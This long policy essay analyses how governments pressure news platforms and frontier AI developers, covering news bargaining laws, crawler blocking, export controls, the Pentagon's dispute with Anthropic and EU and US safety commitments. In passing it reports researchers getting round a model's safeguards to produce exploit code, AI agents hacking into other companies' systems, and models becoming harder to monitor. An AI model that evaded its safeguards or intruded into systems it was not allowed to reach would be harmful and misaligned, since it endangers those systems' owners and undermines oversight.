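Meta has reportedly offered to seek AI licences with Canadian publishers in return for an exemption from the Act. MediaPolicy.ca thinks Meta would have wanted these licences anyway. It already has them with Reuters, News Corp, Fox News, Newsmax and Le Monde, but with no Canadian publisher. An AI licence is a poor substitute for payment under the Act, because the publisher is selling material for answers that may replace visits to its own site. The publisher would also regain its Facebook audience, which it had before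 2023 without selling anything.

Meta may also be trying to get publishers' content without a licence. In October 2026 it changed the terms for business accounts on Facebook and Instagram, including news organisations' accounts. MediaPolicy.ca's *Meta’s next content grab* (2026) says the terms allegedly let Meta take content from an account holder's entire website as well as its posts. Most Canadian online outlets still have accounts, although they can't post news there. After protests, Meta removed the word "training" from the terms, and it says they don't change how it uses web crawlers, the programs that collect pages (Karadeglija, *Canadian news publishers worried about Meta’s new terms of service*, 2026). It has promised to respect publishers' instructions to keep its crawlers out, but the promise isn't in the terms. If Meta can rely on the terms, Canadian publishers will have less to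 sell it.

### Britain gives publishers a way to refuse

The clearest rule on AI answers comes from competition law. On 3 June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also obliges Google to explain how it uses that content. The order covers the AI features in Search and Google's wider AI services, according to the CMA's *Publisher CR final decision*.

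Previously, a website could keep its content out of Google's AI summaries only by leaving ordinary search results too, Computer Weekly reported. This was a bad choice for a newspaper that depended on Google for readers. A witness told the Canadian heritage committee that blocking Google's AI crawler also meant leaving search results (Cartt). That was true for summaries but too broad as a general claim, because Google already had a separate control for AI training.

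Google will offer the new controls worldwide, according to Stan (2026) in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, so Canadian and Australian publishers will benefit from a British rule. It probably helped that Google was already developing such controls, which the CMA took as a sign that complying would not be very burdensome, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*. Google also got nine months to introduce controls for individual pages.

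The CMA expects the order to put publishers in a stronger position to negotiate with Google. The order will help them less if Google can easily replace those that opt out. Mobius and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft or universities, studied answers to 1,974 search queries about the war between the United States and Iran in the summer of 2026. On average, 22.4 publishers had reported each news fact cited in an answer. If some of them opt out, Google can still get the fact from any that remain.

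The ACCC found this imbalance in 2019, when each newspaper needed Google more than Google needed it. An opt-out alone doesn't correct the imbalance, although publishers might do better if they refused together. A war is an extreme case. A planning dispute in a small town may have only one reporter covering it, and Google would have no other source if her newspaper opted out, but far fewer people ask about such a dispute.

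### What does it cost to block AI crawlers?

Publishers can also refuse developers directly by listing the crawlers they want to exclude in a file called robots.txt, though compliance is voluntary. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026; first released December 2025) examined what happened to publishers that did this. About 75% of the 30 large newspaper sites in its main sample blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, mostly from mid-2023.

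Because the sites started blocking in different weeks, Zhao and Berman could compare each one with sites that blocked later or not at all. They used three sources of traffic data to estimate how blocking changed traffic over the following six weeks, and stopped before May 2024, when Google introduced its AI summaries.

| Traffic data | Estimated change in weekly visits | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
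| SimilarWeb, all visits | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush, all visits | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore, panel of human users | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The Comscore estimate is important because it counts only people, which helps test whether the fall is just blocked crawlers disappearing from the visitor count. However, its confidence interval includes zero. The estimates also stop being statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Among the 500 largest news sites, the effect appears mainly in the top 50, with no sign of a fall for those ranked 101 to 500.

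Zhao and Berman found no evidence that sites blocked AI crawlers because their traffic was already falling, and 19 of the 24 sites that blocked them made no other change to their robots.txt files around that time. They suggest that traffic fell after the blocking because assistants mentioned these sites less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. This explanation is less convincing, because assistants sent publishers few readers before May 2024, and it is hard to see how a loss of mentions could reduce a famous newspaper's visits by 7% within weeks.

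Even a temporary loss would weaken a publisher's threat to withhold its work. Suppose a newspaper earns $100 million a year and its revenue is proportional to its visits. A 7% fall in visits would cost it about $2.7 million over 20 weeks, or $7 million over a year. A developer that offered nothing could still expect some newspapers to leave their sites open, and some in the study removed their blocks in 2024.

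The newspapers also increased the interactive elements on their pages by 68% relative to retail sites, perhaps because a model can't easily reproduce them. The share of their job advertisements that were for editorial staff rose too.

### Who gets the licences?

Most of the news publishers known to have deals with AI developers are large. The biggest reported deal is OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, valued it at more than US$250 million over five years, including credits for using OpenAI's products. The Journal also reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times US$20–25 million a year. If the News Corp estimate is right, the company gets about US$50 million a year from OpenAI, more than half of what Google pays all Canadian publishers together.

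Companies tend to announce their most famous partners, so the published list probably makes the deals look more concentrated than they are. But David Skok, whose business news site has 26 staff, has made the same complaint. Developers also have good reason to start with large groups, because one contract with News Corp covers many newspapers, while a contract with a country weekly takes lawyers' time and adds little.

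Marketplaces could reduce that cost. Mobius and colleagues describe how publishers can charge AI crawlers for access through systems from Amazon and Cloudflare, which helps websites manage their traffic. The publisher sets the price but has to guess what its work is worth to the buyer. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a marketplace that would pay publishers according to how much Microsoft's AI services used their content. Its launch partners included the Associated Press, Condé Nast, Vox Media and the owner of USA Today, so it too began with large companies.

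Paying for use requires a rule for dividing the money when several publishers report the same fact. Mobius and colleagues compare three rules. Suppose an answer earns $1.20 and uses two equally valuable facts. Newspapers A, B and C all reported the first fact, and A published it first. Only newspaper D reported the second.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share each fact's value equally | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.60 |
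| Pay whoever published each fact first | $0.60 | $0 | $0 | $0.60 |
| Pay for being indispensable to a complete answer | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.90 |

Under the third rule, each newspaper's share of the money is the chance that it would complete the answer if someone read the four newspapers in random order. D would do so unless it came first, which would happen a quarter of the time, so it gets three-quarters of the money.

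In the war coverage, established outlets with large newsgathering operations got 42% of the value under equal sharing and 46–50% when the first to publish got everything. Paying only the first to publish rewards original reporting, but it also moved money from small publishers to a few large ones. The difference is at most $8 million in every $100 million, so a small publisher may gain more from being admitted to a marketplace than from a better formula for dividing the money.

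A publisher would also struggle to check the calculation, because it can't tell from its own payments whether it was the first source or one of 20. When Mobius and colleagues looked only at the articles retrieved for each question, 86% of the cited facts and comments seemed to have a single source, and the three rules produced almost the same payments. Across the whole collection of articles, only 27% seemed to have a single source.

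### Could a developer do without a country's news?

Developers could almost certainly train models without one country's newspapers, which are a small part of the text they can collect. Models already trained on those newspapers would also keep working. Geist (2026) told the Canadian heritage committee that making developers pay more to include Canadian content risked the same result as the Online News Act, which led Meta to drop Canadian news. His warning is more persuasive for training than it was for links, because Facebook's users could see that the news had gone, while few people would notice that a model had been trained on less of it.

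Retrieval is harder to give up. An assistant, like a search engine, would be a worse product if it couldn't say who had won a Canadian election. But Google needs to link to the local newspaper when people are looking for that newspaper, whereas an assistant needs only the fact. It could get the election result from Reuters, a foreign broadcaster or the electoral authority's website. It would have trouble replacing reports on town councils and local courts. Bargaining laws were supposed to save this kind of reporting, but developers would probably pay least for it.

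A developer could therefore drop a country's publishers more easily than Google could, but it might find it harder to prove that it had. Meta can block a link by its web address, but a fact from a Canadian newspaper may reach an assistant through a foreign outlet's rewrite, an encyclopedia or a user's own question, with nothing to show where it came from. If a law made developers pay whenever their answers used a country's journalism, both regulators and developers would struggle to show whether a given answer had used it. A charge that applied whether or not an assistant used news would avoid that problem, but a government would have to base it on something other than advertising to reach developers that rely on subscriptions.

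## What leverage does a government have over a frontier AI developer?

A frontier AI developer usually has more to lose by leaving a country than Meta had by dropping news, because its models are its main product. But a developer can often avoid a law it dislikes by withholding one model or feature and still selling the rest there.

### Would a developer really leave?

A platform stops carrying news when a law requires it to pay more than news is worth to it plus any charge it would still owe without news. Under a safety law, a developer similarly compares the cost of complying with the profit from whatever it would have to stop selling if it didn't comply.

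Suppose customers in a country spend $1 billion a year on a developer's models, and the developer keeps $400 million of this after paying to run them. A new law requires tests, reports and security measures for the newest model only, and complying costs $50 million a year. Selling that model adds $30 million a year to the profit the developer would make in the country from its older models alone. One feature of the new model accounts for $4 million of that added profit and $10 million of the compliance cost.

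| What the developer does | Profit it gives up | Cost it saves | Result compared with complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the country | $400 million | $50 million | $350 million worse |
| Holds back the newest model | $30 million | $50 million | $20 million better |
| Releases the model without the feature | $4 million | $10 million | $6 million better |

The developer could credibly threaten to hold back its newest model, but not to leave, because the law would have to cost eight times as much before leaving made financial sense. These figures are invented, and the result depends on the size of the market. If the developer's profit in the country were only $40 million, it would leave rather than spend $50 million. Google is closer to Meta's position, since it could withdraw an AI model from a country and still sell search advertising there.

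A government can make holding back a model less attractive by letting a developer sell anything in the country only if it tests all the frontier models it builds, including those it sells only elsewhere. The developer in the example could then avoid the $50 million only by giving up $400 million. Australia's levy works similarly, because a platform owes it whether or not it carries news. But a foreign regulator would be making demands about a model that nobody in its country can buy, and the developer's home government would probably object.

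AI developers also have less reason to fear that other countries will copy a testing rule than platforms have to fear that they will copy a news payment rule, provided the testing rules match. Payments for news add up, so if ten countries each demand $25 million, a platform pays $250 million. A developer can do most safety tests once. If the first country's tests cost $50 million and nine others accept the same results for an extra $1 million each in paperwork, the total is $59 million. A developer has much more reason to fear a rule that delays a release or changes the model, because that could affect its sales everywhere.

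### Who would suffer more?

A developer's threat to leave is also stronger when its customers have no good alternative. Suppose the customers in the example pay $1 billion a year for models that are worth $3 billion to them. If the developer leaves, it loses $400 million a year, and its customers lose up to $2 billion, depending on what they can use instead.

| What customers use instead | Value to them | What they pay | Their loss |
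|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's model of similar quality | $2.8 billion | $1 billion | $200 million |
| A downloadable model that they run themselves | $2.2 billion | $0.5 billion | $300 million |
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $2 billion |

A developer that leaves a country over a rule its rivals accept loses more than its customers do. If all the leading developers leave together, the country has to rely on downloadable models, which anyone can copy and run without the developer's permission. The best of these are some months behind the best closed models, which developers run on their own computers.

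How much that lag matters depends on the task. A law firm that summarises contracts may hardly notice it, but a bank that defends itself with an older model may suffer badly if its attackers have the newest one. Running AI on a large scale also takes advanced chips, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A country that can't buy enough of them can't replace a foreign service just by downloading a model.

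Downloadable models also weaken the government's position. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that a developer loses control of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, once it publishes them. A safety law that drove users from a closed model with working safeguards to a downloadable one whose safeguards they could remove might increase the risk it was meant to reduce. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) says that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left even the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

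### How the United States made Anthropic withdraw two models

A home government can stop a developer from selling its models anywhere, which no host government can do. The United States did this in June 2026.

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners that defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its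 older models stayed available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. They had made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the downloadable Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. This blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests than before. The company also promised the government early access to important new models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day.

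This was a lot to obtain in 18 days, but the order may not have been the only reason. Anthropic had already worked with government testers for almost two years. It had also said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law, though it did not think this order was such a process.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Giving technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but Fable 5's users receive answers, not the model's weights. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, a technique called distillation. But engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from compiled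 software, and the rules still don't treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised these objections, a week before the controls ended. Anthropic had obeyed the order within hours. A court case can take months, and a developer loses sales every day that its best model is unavailable, so even a legally weak order can give the home government a lot of leverage.

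### A voluntary framework or a licence?

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order on access to new models. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary framework in three parts:

- A developer can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of how well models can attack computer systems.
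- The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early.

The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Its critics had worried that voluntary review could turn into licensing. An earlier draft set the period of access at 90 days, according to the legal site Lawfare.

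On 26 June OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company objected to making such government access "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is now voluntary in name only. In his view, OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to treat a request as a command, whatever the order's wording. The Center is a think tank that opposes the administration, but Conner accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to the secrecy and the lack of rules, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions that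 courts can review. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* goes further and calls the result the worst kind of licensing, because the government acted after the release and followed no visible standard.

OpenAI's conduct supports Conner, but two companies in one month are not enough to show that every developer now needs permission. The framework might settle the question, but the administration reportedly finished it in early August without publishing it. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, has sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) raises the most important open question for host governments: whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer might not be allowed to let a host government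 test a model before release.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American government has had less success using its leverage as a customer. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

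According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree on 24 February 2026. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the military, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the models without restrictions. The court noted that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

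After Anthropic refused, the president ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The ban on contractors made refusal much more expensive, because it threatened sales to private companies as well as to the military. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But it still had other customers, and a funding round valued it at $965 billion that year. It kept both of its restrictions and went to court.

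The courts have disagreed about whether the government could do this. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility.

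The cases concern different laws, so a win for Anthropic in California does not remove the designation that the Washington court upheld. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until then, developers can't be sure how far the government may go in punishing a supplier that refuses its demands.

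### What has blocking a chatbot achieved?

A host government can block an AI service. It has no export controls to use against an American model, and few host governments buy enough AI for the loss of their contracts to matter to a developer. Italy was the first to block a service. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT there. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had explained more clearly how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age.

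In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people had been using it to make sexual images of real women and children. The Philippines soon followed. xAI limited Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people, and all three countries had restored access by early February. Regulators in Britain and California were investigating Grok at the same time, so the Asian blocks were not the only pressure on xAI.

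| Government action | What the company risked by refusing | What it conceded |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on Anthropic | Worldwide sales of its newest models | A new classifier and early government access |
| US request to OpenAI | Possibly the same treatment | A limited launch of GPT-5.6 |
| US threat to Anthropic's military business | Government contracts and some private ones | Nothing on the two restrictions |
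| Italy's order to OpenAI | Its Italian users | Privacy information, a right to object and an age check |
| Asian blocks of Grok | Its users in three countries | Limits on editing images of real people |

OpenAI and xAI behaved as the withdrawal condition predicts, since each could regain access to a whole country by making an inexpensive change to its service. These cases therefore show that a government can get a narrow correction by blocking a service. They don't show that it could get an expensive concession, such as a delay to a profitable model. None of these governments obtained the right to test a model for dangerous abilities before its release.

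### Rules in countries without a frontier developer

Most governments that want more than narrow corrections are trying to write rules for models built elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines how far they have got. It defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has enough market size, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how companies deploy models. A jurisdiction counts as a host only if a developer headquartered there has trained a model with more than about 10²⁶ calculations. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fall below that threshold.

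The twenty jurisdictions include the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya. Five researchers searched each one's laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 and found 101 documents on general-purpose AI. They recorded each relevant provision under four headings: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning uses and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing under a heading. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

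Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions under at least three headings, while South Africa had none under any. Only 22% of the provisions were legally binding. Bans on how people use AI systems outnumbered bans on what the systems can do by nearly four to one. A regulator enforcing a ban on use usually has to wait until someone has done harm. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required the developer of a model to have it evaluated. South Korea came closest, with binding duties to assess and manage risk.

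The mapping shows what governments have written down, not what they enforce or could have obtained. Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions instead of sampling them at random, and they built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, so the EU's top result is unsurprising. The small number of binding rules is also weak evidence that these countries lack leverage, since most have never tested it by imposing a duty on a developer.

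Anton Leicht, a policy writer whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks that trying would be a mistake. He argues that:

- the EU's AI Act, the leading attempt to regulate developers from outside, has faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement;
- international agreements can't bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity;
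- Europe could once regulate American technology while few people were paying attention, but AI is now too prominent for that;
- middle powers suffer AI's disruption but receive few of its profits, so their position is getting worse.

He concludes that these countries should concentrate on how people and businesses use AI within their borders. Most of their binding rules already focus on use, and a government has direct power over a local hospital or bank that uses a model.

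But Leicht's evidence from Europe is weaker than it looks. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but the duties it places on developers of general-purpose models began on time. Rules on use also can't deal with every danger. If a model can help someone abroad attack a country's power grid, careful use by local businesses won't prevent the attack. Leicht may still be right that most of these countries can't do much about such dangers alone.

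### Would these countries do better together?

Acting together should help middle powers more with safety rules than it would have helped with news. Suppose ten countries each want a platform to pay $50 million a year for news that is worth $40 million to it. Together, they would be asking for $500 million for news worth $400 million, so the platform would still do better to drop news. Now suppose each country is worth $40 million a year to an AI developer, and a set of safety tests costs $50 million. If only one country required the tests, the developer would leave that country. If all ten required them and accepted the same results, the developer could spend $50 million, plus the cost of some paperwork, to keep $400 million.

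This works only if the ten countries want the same tests, and so far they don't even agree on what to regulate. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or something close to it. Fifteen of those rely on a written description of the technology or its output. Only the EU and South Korea also use a measurable threshold and can formally designate a model. A developer could be regulated in one country and exempt in another for reasons unrelated to risk.

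A group would also have to decide whether to regulate a model or the documents that come with it. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over how far European rules spread. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full paperwork only to Europeans. The other replies that the EU's code of practice requires safety measures in the model itself, and that a separate model for each market would be too expensive. Both could be right, because a required report may help only the countries that demand it, while a safeguard built into the model could protect everyone. But the safeguard would affect the developer's worldwide business more, so the developer will resist it harder.

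The group could also break up. The United States could threaten tariffs against the member that depends most on its market, as it did with Canada over its digital services tax. According to Schwab and colleagues, Chatham House, a British policy institute, doubts that governments will coordinate meaningfully before a cross-border AI crisis forces them to. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that Britain has neither America's direct influence over the industry nor the EU's power to shape markets. Britain did help to bring the United States and China together behind a declaration on AI safety in 2023, but a declaration doesn't oblige a developer to do anything.

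Belfield suggests using access to advanced chips to make governments join. Under his plan, an international agency would check each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without approved rules could not import the most advanced chips. This is plausible because only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in the chip supply chain. Taiwan and South Korea, both on the list of twenty, are important to that chain. But Belfield designed the plan around existing American export controls, and it depends on the US government's support. Taiwan, which relies on the United States for its defence, is unlikely to withhold chips from American developers to make them accept foreign safety rules.

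### Why safety is harder to enforce than payment

It is much harder to check whether a model is safe enough than whether Google has paid C$100 million, which anyone with access to the accounts can confirm. In June the US government restricted Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, because it thought the weakness in the model was serious. Anthropic thought the weakness was minor, and the industry had no agreed scale for settling the matter. Anthropic has since proposed one, which scores a technique for getting round safeguards by how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it and how easily they can find it.

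The same problem came up in court in May, when one of the Washington judges hearing the Pentagon case called Anthropic's model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the American government struggles to judge these systems, a smaller country with few technical staff and no early access will struggle more.

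Penalties have to be larger when verification is weak. Suppose complying with a law costs a developer $50 million a year. A fine slightly above $50 million is enough to make complying worthwhile if the regulator catches every breach, but the fine has to exceed $500 million if it catches only one in ten. Canada's maximum for a first violation of its news law, C$10 million, would be far too low unless the regulator could prove that the breach had continued for many days.

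Safety rules also have no supporters like the publishers, because nobody receives a similar payment when a developer tests its model properly. Auditors would earn some fees, but businesses that want the newest model are likely to be a stronger lobby, and they would blame the government for any delay. Blocking Grok was politically easy, perhaps partly because the images were visible, the victims were identifiable, and officials could check whether the chatbot still produced such images. A model's ability to help design a weapon, however, has none of these features until someone uses it.

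AI rules that don't pay a domestic industry do have one advantage for governments, because a foreign government would find them harder to present as disguised protectionism. Meta could complain that Australia's levy took money from American companies and gave it to Australian ones, but a rule that requires every developer to run the same tests doesn't enrich local competitors.

A host government also loses more if it fails to reach a deal than it did with news. When Meta removed news from Facebook in Canada, the missing links put nobody in danger. If a developer withholds a powerful model from a country, people elsewhere can still use it to attack that country's computer systems, and the country's own defenders go without it. After the June shutdown, some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before Anthropic's international partners did. Those partners' governments had no dispute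 with Anthropic, but the partners' access still depended on a decision in Washington.

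## How do AI developers respond to regulation?

AI developers have mostly stayed in markets where they face regulation and tried to change what the rules require. They have delayed products, accepted some voluntary terms and refused others, made promises that no law enforces, and lobbied over the wording of bills. Some of their strongest models also fall outside rules that apply only when a developer releases a model or uses a very large amount of computing power to train it.

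### OpenAI's threat to leave Europe

The best-known threat to leave came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 24 May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, he said in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. He was worried that the Act might class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave.

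*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article on the case for loosening AI rules, cites the remark as an example of companies using competition to argue against regulation. That seems a little unfair to Altman, who was talking about whether OpenAI could comply. He also wasn't against regulation in general. Eight days earlier, he had told a US Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models.

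The AI Act became law in 2024 without treating all general-purpose models as high-risk, so OpenAI got much of what it wanted. But OpenAI and other companies had also privately lobbied officials on this point, and we can't tell whether OpenAI's public threat to leave Europe, which it didn't carry out, made any difference.

### Products that reached Europe late or not at all

Several developers have held back a single product from a market, which costs them far less than leaving it. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 but didn't offer it in the EU until the end of February 2025. Google added AI summaries to search results in the US in May 2024 and in the first EU countries about ten months later.

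Meta paused the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, in June 2024 after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to delay training models on European users' public posts. In March 2025 Meta launched a text-only version not trained on those posts. The pause looks like a response to a real legal doubt, because the regulator had raised a specific question and Meta launched the product once it had a version that avoided the question.

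Meta's reasons for withholding its Llama models are less clear. In July 2024 it said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still gave people and companies based in the EU no right to use the models directly, although they could use products that others had built with them. Meta may have had genuine doubts about privacy law. But the exclusion also gave European software companies a reason to ask their governments for looser rules, which Meta was publicly requesting too.

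A company can have good reason to delay a launch even if it isn't trying to pressure anyone. Suppose a product would earn $5 million a month in profit in Europe, but launching it now carries a 2% risk of a $1 billion fine. Waiting three months for legal advice costs $15 million in lost profit, which is less than the expected fine of $20 million. If the advice removes the risk, the company should wait. A delay looks more like pressure if it continues after the regulator has answered the company's questions, or if the company offers to end it in return for a change in the law.

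### Who signed the EU's code of practice?

The EU published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models. Developers are subject to the AI Act whether or not they sign the code, but signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following it. The Commission also promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, which makes its demands easier to predict.

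| Developer | Decision | Reason or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Saw the code as a workable way to meet EU rules and grow in Europe |
| Google | Signed | Thought the final text better than earlier drafts, but feared slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets |
| Mistral | Signed | Had joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act |
| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter | Called the copyright chapter overreach |
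| Meta | Refused | Complained of legal uncertainty and of terms stricter than the Act |

Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also signed, and by September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 companies. It did not include the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models Europeans can download.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). According to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, he also thought the code could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies. When Google said on 30 July that it would sign, Meta was the only American technology giant to have refused (Kroet, 2025).

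Google and Meta had split in much the same way in Canada, where Google settled and Meta removed news from its platforms. In both cases Google accepted terms it disliked in return for more certainty. Signing the code also gave Google some influence over how the EU applies it, because signatories have a joint taskforce chaired by the EU's AI Office. Google said it would work with that office to keep the code "proportionate".

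But Meta gave up much less in Europe than in Canada. It removed nothing from the market when it refused to sign, and it only has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. So its refusal is poor evidence that it would withdraw its AI products from Europe if the Act became stricter.

A company can reasonably choose to sign or not. Suppose signing costs $20 million a year more than complying by other means, and a serious breach could bring a $1 billion fine. The company should then sign if doing so lowers the risk of that fine by more than two percentage points a year. Meta objected to the terms themselves, so it probably put the cost of signing higher than Google did. It may also have thought signing would do little to lower its risk.

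Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with $200 billion in revenue could be fined $6 billion. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models must deal with risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

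Companies that signed have still faced questions from the Commission. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more information about recent safety incidents (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), including how many there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations.

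### The White House Accord

The United States has no federal AI safety law, and the largest developers have made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI's president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI. The signing came five weeks before the midterm elections and shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

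The companies largely wrote the terms themselves. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the Accord and circulated a draft. Nvidia's chief executive and officials helped shape the text. Microsoft's heads and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* describes four layers of control. The Accord set no deadlines for them, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. The table combines the four layers with the deadlines from Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

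| Promise | Deadline | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | A plan by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
| An internal team that checks these controls | 31 December 2026 | How independent the team is from managers who want to release models |
| An outside auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish |
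| An independent board committee that receives the reports | First compliance review by 31 January 2027 | Whether it meets on time, since the companies promised only to "aim" for this date |

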